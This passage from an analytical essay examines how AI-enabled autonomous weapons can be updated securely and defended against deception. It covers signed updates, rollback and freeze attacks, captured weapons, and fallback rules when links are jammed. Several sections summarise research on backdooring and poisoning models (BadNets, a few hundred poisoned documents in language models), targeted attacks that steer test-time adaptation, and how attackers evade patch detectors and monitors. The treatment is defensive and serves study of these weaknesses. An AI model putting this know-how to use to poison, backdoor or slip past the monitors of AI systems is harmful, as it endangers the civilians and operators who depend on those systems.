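For urgent fixes, requiring signatures from three of eight signers may be better than requiring three of four. The rule rarely delays a release. It does make it easier for an attacker to steal enough keys, but the attacker is still about 50 times less likely to succeed than if there were only one key. That estimate assumes the thefts are independent, which they may not be. If all the signers keep their keys on the same model of device, one flaw in that device could expose every key.

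The Update Framework's specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if thieves steal enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, because they may already have installed malware on the machines. Uptane's guide recommends updating every vehicle by hand after a serious key theft, for example at a dealer. To do the same during a war, an army would have to pull its weapons back to a depot.

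### Old files and wrong clocks

An enemy who has recorded an old update can send it again, and its signature will still be valid. Installing it would bring back every weakness that later updates fixed. To prevent this rollback attack, the weapon stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

In a freeze attack, the enemy blocks new releases and keeps sending the old list of approved files, so the weapon does not detect that it is out of date. Expiry dates on the lists limit how long this can work. Uptane's guide suggests about a day for most of the director's lists and about a year for the root list. A vehicle can still start with its installed software after a list expires, but it can't use that list to install anything new.

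Expiry checks require a reliable clock. If an enemy sets a weapon's clock back, the weapon may accept an expired list, and if the enemy sets it far ahead, the weapon will reject a valid one. Uptane's guide advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers often spoof civilian signals. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are harder to fake, but an enemy can still jam those signals.

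None of these checks can guarantee that an update arrives. The Update Framework's specification acknowledges that an attacker who controls the connection can always block delivery. The design only ensures that the weapon detects the problem.

### Verified start-up and a spare copy

A signature check before installation can't detect changes an intruder makes to the software afterwards, so verified start-up repeats the check every time the weapon switches on. A small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the perception model.

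The weapon needs other software to run if a check fails, so engineers can give it two storage areas. The weapon writes the update to the area it isn't using, restarts from there and tests itself. If the test fails, it goes back to the other copy. Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, a design document for embedded devices, calls for this kind of automatic recovery where technicians can't easily reach a device. The update process should also withstand power loss, dropped connections and full storage. The spare copy takes up memory, and the Uptane standard notes that some vehicle processors don't have enough to undo a bad installation.

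A startup self-test can detect software that crashes or can't read the camera, but it probably won't detect a model that mistakes buses for tanks, because there may be no buses in view during the test.

### Going back to an older version

Suppose version 7 of a weapon's software doesn't recognise tanks with tires. Version 8 does, but after installing it, units discover that it also attacks buses. They want version 7 back, but rollback protection stops them from reinstalling it.

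Uptane vehicles use a number called a release counter to decide whether a file is too old. If a manufacturer gave every release the same counter, vehicles would accept any of them, and an intruder who controlled the director could install any old version. Uptane's guide therefore advises against this and recommends raising the counter whenever a vehicle must not return to an earlier version. To restore older software, the holders of the offline keys sign it again with a higher counter.

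| Release | Perception model | Counter | Would a weapon running version 8 accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | Misses tanks with tires | 7 | No |
| Version 8 | Recognises them but attacks buses | 8 | Already installed |
| Version 9 | The same as version 7 | 9 | Yes |
| Version 10 | Recognises them and spares buses | 10 | Yes |

An enemy who has kept a copy of version 7 can't turn it into version 9 without the keys. But the weapons may keep attacking buses until enough signers are available and the weapons receive version 9, which will make them miss tanks with tires again.

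Version 9 also remains a risk after version 10 comes out. A weapon that has installed version 10 will refuse version 9, but an intruder who controls the director could still send it to a weapon that runs version 8 or earlier. Uptane's guide recommends removing obsolete files from the approved list and making the list expire sooner. However, a vehicle that has been out of contact may need to install one of the removed files before it can install the newest one.

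If version 8 also fixed a security flaw, signing all of version 7 again would bring the flaw back. The force could instead restore only the old perception model and keep the repaired code. Testers would then have to check that the two work together, because they may never have run that combination.

The spare copy raises the same conflict. If a weapon returns to its old software whenever the new version fails to start, an enemy may try to force that return, for example by interrupting the power. Designers can allow the return only until the new version passes its self-test. The weapon then raises its stored counter, rejects the old copy, and overwrites that copy with the new version to keep a spare. If a fault appears later, only a newly signed release can restore the old software.

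### Delivering updates at the front

The US military has been adapting the car industry's methods for secure software updates. *Secure Software Updates for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Mott, Mikulski and Pereira, 2022) announced a plan to add secure updates to military robots. *Secure Update Process for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2023) reported a working system built on a framework designed for the automotive industry.

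The U.S. Navy tested "zero trust" security with uncrewed vessels during its 2024 Trident Warrior exercise. Zero trust requires every user and device to keep proving its identity, even inside the network. In 2026 the trade publication ExecutiveBiz described keeping up with software updates as a growing challenge for the Navy as it adds more uncrewed vehicles.

Jamming makes updates harder to deliver to weapons than to cars. Uptane assumes that vehicles can connect to its servers, and according to its standard, a vehicle that stays offline for a long time may miss required updates, including new keys. Even a working radio link may be slow. At 100 kilobits a second, a 100-megabyte model takes more than two hours to arrive, while a two-megabyte patch takes less than three minutes.

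A patch contains only the differences from an earlier version, so it works only on weapons running that version. If five versions are in use, the force needs five patches or one full copy of the new software that works on all of them.

*SwarmUpdate* (2025) tested patches for AI models in simulated swarms of different kinds of drone. Sending patches instead of whole models cut update time by up to 72.3 percent without much loss of accuracy. Its method for spreading updates through the swarm was up to 47.7 percent faster than a standard method called gossip, but had 19.7 percent more overhead.

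Soldiers can also carry an update by hand. The Uptane standard describes a manufacturer sending USB drives to car owners to fix faulty door locks. The weapon checks the signatures on the file, so the force doesn't have to trust the drive or everyone who has handled it. Expiry dates make this harder. If the approved list expires after one day and a courier needs three, the weapon will reject a good update. Extending the limit to 14 days solves this but gives an enemy up to 14 days to hide newer releases.

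Because of these delays, weapons will run different versions at the same time. If an update reaches 80 percent of the weapons that still lack it each week, 200 of 1,000 weapons will have the old version after one week, 40 after two and eight after three. Weapons that share information may misread each other's messages if an update changes their format.

Uptane's director keeps an inventory of what each vehicle last reported. For a weapon at the front, that report may be weeks old, and the weapon may have installed only part of a later update. So somebody has to check the version on the weapon itself before a mission.

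A military also has to decide how much control to leave with the manufacturer. Uptane's guide describes two arrangements for fleet owners such as armed forces:

- The fleet owner runs the only director and decides which of the manufacturer's signed files to install. An intruder who takes over that director can send harmful combinations.
- The fleet owner and the manufacturer each run a director, and both must agree to every installation. An intruder would have to take over both directors, but the manufacturer can block an update.

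The second arrangement seems to conflict with President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, under which no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Even under the first arrangement, the manufacturer has to sign each new file. A military that wants to install fixes without the manufacturer's consent needs its own signing keys and people who can write the fixes.

### Captured weapons

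An enemy who captures an updated weapon may be able to copy its newest defences and compute new attacks on its model. The enemy may also compare the new version with an older one, as attackers do with patches for commercial software, and find a flaw to use against weapons still running the old version.

The more weapons receive an update, the sooner the enemy is likely to capture one that has it. Suppose each weapon has a 0.5 percent chance of being captured intact. The chance that the enemy gets at least one updated weapon is 39 percent if 100 weapons have the update, and more than 99 percent if 1,000 do. A force could keep its best defence off most weapons until a major battle, but those weapons would stay vulnerable in the meantime.

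A captured weapon doesn't let the enemy sign updates, because it contains only the public keys for checking them. It may also contain secrets, such as the key it uses to identify itself and to decrypt files. The enemy could use these to pose as the weapon and request the next fix. The force should therefore remove every missing weapon from its inventory, even if it doesn't know whether the enemy has recovered the weapon.

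Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture*, a web page for a white paper, recommends encryption, rapid erasure of data and verified start-up. The company claims that with its design, a downed drone yields "nothing of value" even to an enemy with full access to it. Mercury sells this protection, and the claim is hard to accept without public tests. A weapon has to decrypt its model to use it, and a crash may damage the part meant to erase the model. It is safer to assume that the enemy will eventually learn what is in any widely used version.

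### Attacks that a valid signature doesn't catch

A malicious file can have a valid signature, because a signature shows only that the right people approved the file. Intruders altered the SolarWinds software before the company signed it, so the update's signature was valid. The Uptane standard excludes this and other supply chain compromises from its scope.

Uptane's guide points to a separate framework, in-toto, for this problem. The software's owner lists each step in producing it and who may carry out that step. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files involved, and in-toto compares these records with the list. For a perception model, the steps might be collecting pictures, labelling them, training the model, compressing it and testing it. The records would show if somebody swapped the model between training and testing, but not if an authorised labeller had been bribed.

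Suppliers of parts and software need checks too. The industry group AUVSI launched a cybersecurity and supply-chain certification for ground robots, including military ones, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *AUVSI Launches “Trusted UGV” Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Certification at XPONENTIAL 2025* (2025). Certification may reveal careless suppliers, but a skilled intruder can still break into a certified company.

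Poisoned training data can pass every signature check. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a backdoored road-sign model could work normally on ordinary signs but read stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90 percent of the time. After they retrained a backdoored model to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by about 25 percent on average. An update that starts from a backdoored model may therefore keep the backdoor.

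Adding more clean data may not protect a model from poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The same number may not apply to a weapon's perception model. If it did, 250 poisoned frames would be hard to find in a collection as large as the five million combat frames that Ukraine is opening to British companies. Only one frame in 20,000 would be poisoned, so somebody who inspected 1,000 frames at random would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

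Developers can make poisoning harder by recording where every picture came from and limiting how many come from any one source. They can also train separate models on data from different sources and investigate pictures on which the models disagree. These checks work poorly if the enemy stages a scene for a friendly drone to film, because the records will correctly show that the pictures came from a trusted drone. Urgent fixes are especially vulnerable to poisoning. If engineers have only 100 pictures of tanks with tires, they may need to keep even the doubtful ones.

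### When an honest update fails

An update can also do damage without an enemy. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). They appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

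Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Banks gave a similar explanation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime if organisations aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

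Staged release limits the damage a bad update can do by sending it to a few machines first. Uptane's guide recommends trying new software on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. A force could start with weapons on a test range, continue with a small share of those in the field, and update the others only if nothing goes wrong.

The size of the early group determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault makes one weapon in 100 fail on its first mission, a group of 20 has only an 18 percent chance of showing it. As in testing, it takes about 300 weapons to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. The group should also cover different conditions, because weapons used only in a desert won't reveal a fault that appears only in snow.

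Staging also keeps the remaining weapons exposed to the enemy's attack for longer. Suppose a force has 1,000 weapons and updates 100 of them two days before the rest. If the update is sound, the other 900 stay exposed for two extra days, or 1,800 weapon-days. If it is faulty and a corrected version takes five days, staging saves those 900 weapons from running faulty software for five days, or 4,500 weapon-days, but they stay exposed to the attack during that time.

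Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how bad the fault might be. Let q be the chance that the update is faulty, and let a day with the fault be w times as bad as a day of exposure. If the early group always reveals the fault within two days, staging is better when

4,500 × q × (w − 1) > 1,800 × (1 − q).

If a fault would be twice as bad as exposure, staging is better only when the update is at least 29 percent likely to be faulty. If the fault would be 11 times as bad, perhaps because the weapon would attack buses, a chance of about 4 percent is enough. A force could therefore release a new radio frequency to every weapon at once but stage a new perception model, even when both are urgent.

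The force also has to recognise when an update has gone wrong. A company's server usually reports a crash, but a weapon that stops responding may have crashed because of the update, been jammed or been shot down. Comparing updated weapons with similar ones that still run the old version helps separate these causes. But if contact is lost with 12 of 100 updated weapons and 10 of 100 others, the difference could easily be due to chance. Weapons that return can provide better evidence, because engineers can check their recordings for mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

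## What should a weapon do until the fix arrives?

A force that discovers an attack has to decide what to do with its fielded weapons long before a fix is tested, approved and delivered. It can keep using them as before, limit what or where they may attack, return target selection to operators, or withdraw them.

| Response | Main cost | How the enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the weapon | Missed targets or wrongful attacks, depending on the countermeasure | Repeat the same countermeasure |
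| Narrow its targets or area | Anything outside the limits is safe from the weapon | Move equipment outside the limits |
| Return decisions to an operator | Staff time and dependence on a radio link | Jam the link |
| Withdraw it | All of its military value | Attack while it is missing |

The choice depends mostly on what kind of mistake the countermeasure causes. Tires make the weapon miss tanks, but they don't make it more likely to attack a bus. A weapon that used to recognise 80 percent of tanks and now recognises 20 percent still destroys some. The danger is that a commander relies on it to stop an armoured assault. A pattern that made buses look like tanks would be much worse, because civilians could die every day the weapon stayed in use. Early reports may not show which problem a force has, so it should probably assume the worse one near civilians.

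Narrowing the area where the weapon may attack can prevent a lot of harm without changing the model. Suppose a countermeasure makes the weapon mistake 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. It would make 20 mistakes a day in a town where it encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, and one every five days on a closed road where it encounters ten a day. But if the weapon is confined to the road, the enemy can avoid it by driving tanks through the town.

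Commanders can usually restrict a weapon quickly. The Department of Defense's directive requires controls that let trained operators switch functions on and off, and a stricter limit normally stays within the weapon's existing approval. According to the directive's flow chart, using the weapon only against targets an operator has selected doesn't need senior review either. Loosening a limit is harder because it may take the weapon outside what officials approved.

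The directive also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate weapons that show unintended behaviour, but it sets no error rate at which somebody must do so. It also doesn't favour withdrawal whenever there is doubt, since its definition of failure states that reducing the risk to an acceptable level doesn't mean "never engaging targets". It leaves commanders to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and for how long.

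### How a weapon might detect deception

All of these responses depend on detecting the attack. The simplest sign that software on the weapon can look for is a low confidence score. A model that gives an object 0.55 for "tank" and 0.45 for "truck" is close to guessing, so the weapon can hold its fire. This works badly when the model gives a wrong label a high score. It may give a tank covered in tires 0.97 for "scrap heap", and an enemy who computes a pattern to fool the model can choose one that produces a high score.

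Another method is to check for unusual inputs. The model represents each object internally as a list of numbers. The software compares this list with the lists for the model's training pictures and raises an alarm if it is far from all of them. A tank with tires might well set off this alarm, but so might a tractor pulling an unfamiliar trailer.

Disagreement between sensors can also reveal an attack. If a drone's satellite receiver shows a jump of three kilometres in one second while its motion sensors show steady flight, at least one of them is wrong. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that controls physical equipment, favours checks of this kind, which test data against physics or a record of where the data came from. They are harder to defeat than a check on how a picture looks, but they don't help with the tires, because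 a tank covered in tires is physically possible.

False alarms limit what any of these methods can do. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of disguised tanks and only 2 percent of everything else. If a weapon encounters 10,000 objects and ten are disguised tanks, the monitor flags nine of the tanks and about 200 other objects, so about one alarm in 23 is real.

The same monitor is more useful to a headquarters that collects alarms from the whole fleet. If 10,000 ordinary objects normally produce about 200 alarms, chance alone will rarely push the number above 230. If the enemy put tires on 100 tanks, the count would rise to about 290. Analysts would know that something had changed, but couldn't yet tell which alarms were real. Fog or a new season could cause a similar rise, so somebody still has to look at the pictures.

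### What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The most extensive recent comparison of defences against adversarial patches is by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences on 11 object detectors, using patches made in 13 ways. Most of the defences try to find the patch and remove it from the picture. The main test used patches that hide people, and it measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

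Without any defence, the average score was 30.7. The next table gives the results for four of the defences.

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected than NutNet |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |

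NutNet had the best average and was among the fastest. PAD held up better against attackers who designed patches specifically to beat it, probably because it relies on a large, complicated model that is hard to compute an attack against. That model may also be why PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 600 metres. PAD also did worse than many rivals on real photographs, where it tended to mistake people for patches. In a weapon, that error could erase from the picture a civilian standing next to the target.

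Slow detection is a general problem. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay in a power grid, which works in cycles of four milliseconds, while one method of spotting faked recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. They conclude that detectors shouldn't make the final decision in safety-critical systems. Detectors can contribute evidence, but something else has to keep the system safe when they are late or wrong.

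*SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch detector tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. As the attacker made patches harder to detect, their ability to fool the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's ability to find them. An enemy may therefore have to choose between a patch that fools the object detector and one that escapes detection. The experiment used single patches on pictures of pedestrians, so the result may not hold for a tank, which has room for many.

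Attack detectors go out of date too. Zheng and colleagues tested the defence SAC on a clothing pattern it hadn't been trained on, and it scored 4.2. After they retrained it on a much wider collection of patches, which still didn't include that pattern, it scored 71.3. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. A monitor may therefore miss the new countermeasures it is meant to catch, so it needs its own updates and regression tests.

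### When nobody can answer

The obvious response to an alarm is to show it to a person, who can often recognise a tank under a pile of tires at a glance. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended to either break it off or seek an operator's input.

When the enemy jams the link, a weapon can only end the engagement, because the directive doesn't let it treat the lack of a reply as approval to continue. A drone might then fly home, circle until the link returns or come down somewhere empty, and each can mean losing the drone as well as the target.

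Another gap in the rule is that the software can apply it only if something shows that the engagement has gone wrong. When a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank in the permitted area at the permitted time, every check passes, so the operator gets no request.

A cautious fallback also gives the enemy a new countermeasure. If every alarm makes the weapon hold its fire, a tank crew can protect itself without fooling the perception model. It can display anything that sets off the alarm, such as a crude printed patch, and jam the link so that no operator can order the weapon to fire. The fallback may still be worth using because it protects civilians, but a force should expect the enemy to trigger it on purpose.

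Even with a working link, operators can run out of time. If 50 drones each send one request a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to answer, the force needs 17 operators who do nothing else. Because only one alarm in 23 is real, tired operators will also probably start to dismiss alarms.

A force can set several levels of fallback before launch. With a good link and no alarms, the weapon might attack any permitted target. After an alarm it might need an operator's consent, and if the link then fails it might attack only targets that the countermeasure doesn't affect, such as a radar it can identify by its transmissions. Sofia and colleagues' white paper describes a similar idea, in which monitoring during use lets a system lose some functions gradually instead of failing outright. It also includes automatic changes in how much risk the system accepts. That is reasonable for a communications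 network, but for a weapon a commander should decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, so the levels should be fixed in advance. Sofia and colleagues also want civilian methods validated under hostile conditions before armed forces depend on them.

### Models that adjust during use

A weapon could try to repair its own model instead of holding its fire. In onboard adaptation, a system changes its own model or behaviour during use, without an official update. Researchers call this test-time adaptation when it is applied to recognition models. The model has no labels during use to show which of its answers were correct, so it has to learn from the pictures alone.

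One method updates the model's normalisation, a step that rescales numbers inside the network. Suppose a layer measures brightness, and in the training pictures the average was 100 and the standard deviation 20. A tank with a brightness of 120 gets the value (120 − 100)/20 = 1. In fog, the pictures are brighter and have less contrast, so the average rises to 160, the standard deviation falls to 10, and the same tank measures 170. With the training average and standard deviation, its value is now (170 − 100)/20 = 3.5, which the next layer rarely received in training. With those of the recent pictures, its value is (170 − 160)/10 = 1 again.

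A second method, entropy minimisation, adjusts the parameters to make the model more certain. If p is the probability the model gives to "tank" and there are only two classes, the entropy is

H = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

H is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Training the model to lower H therefore pushes each score toward 0 or 1, whichever is already closer. If the model gives a tank in fog a score of 0.6, adaptation might raise it to 0.9.

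The gains can be large. *Tent* (2021), which introduced a leading method of this type, reported that the method cut the error rate from about 41 percent to 14 percent on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur and weather effects. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) also describes substantial improvements from updating normalisation or using other simple objectives that need no labels.

Those tests changed the conditions for every picture at once, as fog does, but tires change only the pictures they appear in. If the model gives a tank with tires a score of 0.3, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to move the score toward 0.1, so adaptation makes the mistake worse unless changes learned from other pictures happen to raise the score above 0.5. An engineer with a few labelled photographs would not have this problem, because the labels identify the tanks.

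Electronic warfare suits adaptation better than target recognition does. In the early 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started two programmes to develop systems that could respond to unfamiliar signals during a mission instead of after months of laboratory work. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare dealt with wireless communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures dealt with radars. Little about their performance is public, but a jammer can often detect whether its response worked. If a radar keeps tracking the aircraft, the jammer can try something else. A weapon that has just fired at a bus may get no signal that it was wrong. A failed jamming technique also endangers mainly the aircraft that used it, although jamming can disrupt civilian signals.

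### Steering the adaptation

A model that learns from whatever it encounters can also learn from what an enemy shows it. In the fog example, an enemy could fill a tenth of the recent pictures with very bright objects that measure 260. The average would rise from 160 to 170, and the tank's value would drop from 1 to 0, even though nobody had changed the tank or the picture of it.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) developed a more precise attack. They studied a service that collects pictures from several users into a batch, adapts its model to the batch and then classifies the pictures. The attacker contributes some of the pictures, changing each pixel by at most about 6 percent of its range. Some other pictures in the batch contain a trigger, such as a small patch, but the attacker can't otherwise see or change them. The attacker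 wants the adapted model to give every picture with the trigger one chosen label and classify the rest normally.

The attack succeeded on 67 to 97 percent of the pictures with the trigger, across three image collections, two triggers and five adaptation methods. Without the attack, fewer than 4 percent got the chosen label. The result resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker never touched the training data. The attacker needed the original model's parameters, which an enemy might get from a captured weapon, but didn't need to know how the model adapted.

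The usual defences did poorly:

- Discarding pictures about which the model is uncertain failed, because the attacker's pictures made the model more certain than ordinary ones did.
- Using the median of a batch instead of the average still left the attack with about 80 percent success.
- Averaging the model's parameters over many updates, so that no single batch has much influence, cut success to about 13 percent. Simple changes to the attacker's pictures, such as blurring and flipping, brought it back to about 41 percent.

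Watching the fleet for a change in the mix of answers might not reveal the attack either. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack shifted that mix by 0.006 on a standard measure, compared with more than 0.03 for an older attack that affected whole classes.

A weapon is a harder target than this service. It would normally adapt to its own video, so the enemy would have to put physical objects in front of the camera instead of submitting files, which makes small changes to pixels difficult to control. The experiments also used classifiers rather than object detectors. But an army that holds the ground decides much of what a drone sees there, and it can park the same decoys along a road for weeks.

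### The argument over locked models

Supporters of onboard adaptation can argue that it shortens the time a drone is exposed to a new attack. A drone that adapts in seconds doesn't have to wait for a fix to be developed, tested, legally reviewed and transmitted, and jamming can't block an update made on the drone itself. Adaptation also makes the models in a fleet less alike, so they may not share every weakness.

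That drift is also the main objection to adaptation. After a week of adapting, 1,000 drones may have 1,000 different models, each shaped by what its cameras happened to record and in what order. At about 1,500 trials per model, checking how often they mistake civilian vehicles for tanks would take 1.5 million trials, and the results would no longer apply as soon as the drones flew again. A lawyer would have no fixed version to review. After a wrongful attack, investigators could reconstruct what happened only if the drone had recorded its changing parameters and either survived or transmitted the record before it was destroyed.

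The US Department of Defense's public directive has no rule specifically about weapons that learn during use, and its requirement to test later changes could be read to include or exclude changes a weapon makes to its own model. If they are included, the weapon would have to stop and be retested before firing again, which defeats the purpose of letting it adapt during use. If they are excluded, a weapon could change more in an afternoon than it would in an official update, with less scrutiny. The directive also requires tests to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, so testers could at least examine the method of adaptation before the weapon is fielded, though not every model it will produce.

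Other militaries mostly state general principles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares several of them. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. Neither bans adaptation, but it is hard to see how an officer can take responsibility for a model that no person has examined. Judging by their positions on self-changing weapons, France and China worry more about a weapon that rewrites its own limits than about one that adjusts to fog.

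In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended limits on the targets, area and duration of other autonomous weapons. A weapon whose recognition model changes between launch and attack would have trouble meeting the standard of predictability, unless the changes were too small to alter what it attacks.

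Researchers disagree partly about who should do the adapting. Dai and colleagues want defenders to recover quickly, even from attacks they know only from seeing them used. A drone could pursue that goal, but so could engineers at a base, who would have people to label the pictures and testers to check the result. Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments are a reason to prefer the engineers.

### Adapting within limits

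A compromise would let a weapon adapt within preset limits and return automatically to its locked model. Designers might allow changes only to the normalisation, cap how far any parameter can move, and erase all changes after each mission. The weapon could also carry a few hundred labelled pictures of tanks and civilian vehicles, test the adapted model on them after every change, and go back to the locked model if mistakes increased.

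The published evidence only partly supports this. Parameter averaging, which slows adaptation, was the most effective defence that Nguyen and Nguyen tested, so limits on the speed of change probably help. But attacks that weren't designed to beat that defence still succeeded about two times in five. The methods they attacked mostly adjust only the normalisation layers, so restricting changes to those layers isn't enough. Erasing the changes after a mission wouldn't stop the attack, because it takes effect in the same batch that carries the attacker's pictures. Tests on stored pictures without the trigger would also give normal results, as they do with a backdoor.

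If the weapon adapted because tires had defeated the locked model, returning to that model restores the weakness. An enemy who can trigger the return, perhaps by making the adapted model fail its check, can then use tires again.

Designers can get a firmer guarantee by letting the adapted model block attacks but not add them. Suppose the weapon runs both models and attacks only if both identify a tank. However badly the adaptation goes, it then can't cause an attack on a bus that the locked model would have spared, and the old test results still set a maximum on mistakes about civilians. But adaptation also can't recover any of the tanks that the locked model misses, which was the reason for adapting to the tires. An enemy could also manipulate the adapted model into blocking attacks on real tanks.

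As with an added module, the weapon could ask an operator about objects that only the adapted model identifies as tanks, at least while the link works. Engineers could also use those pictures, once a person had labelled them, to develop the official fix. There seems to be no public test of this on a weapon, or on a drone's object detector facing an enemy who knows how it adapts. Until there is one, the case for onboard adaptation is much stronger for choosing a radio frequency or coping with a jammed satellite signal than for identifying tanks.
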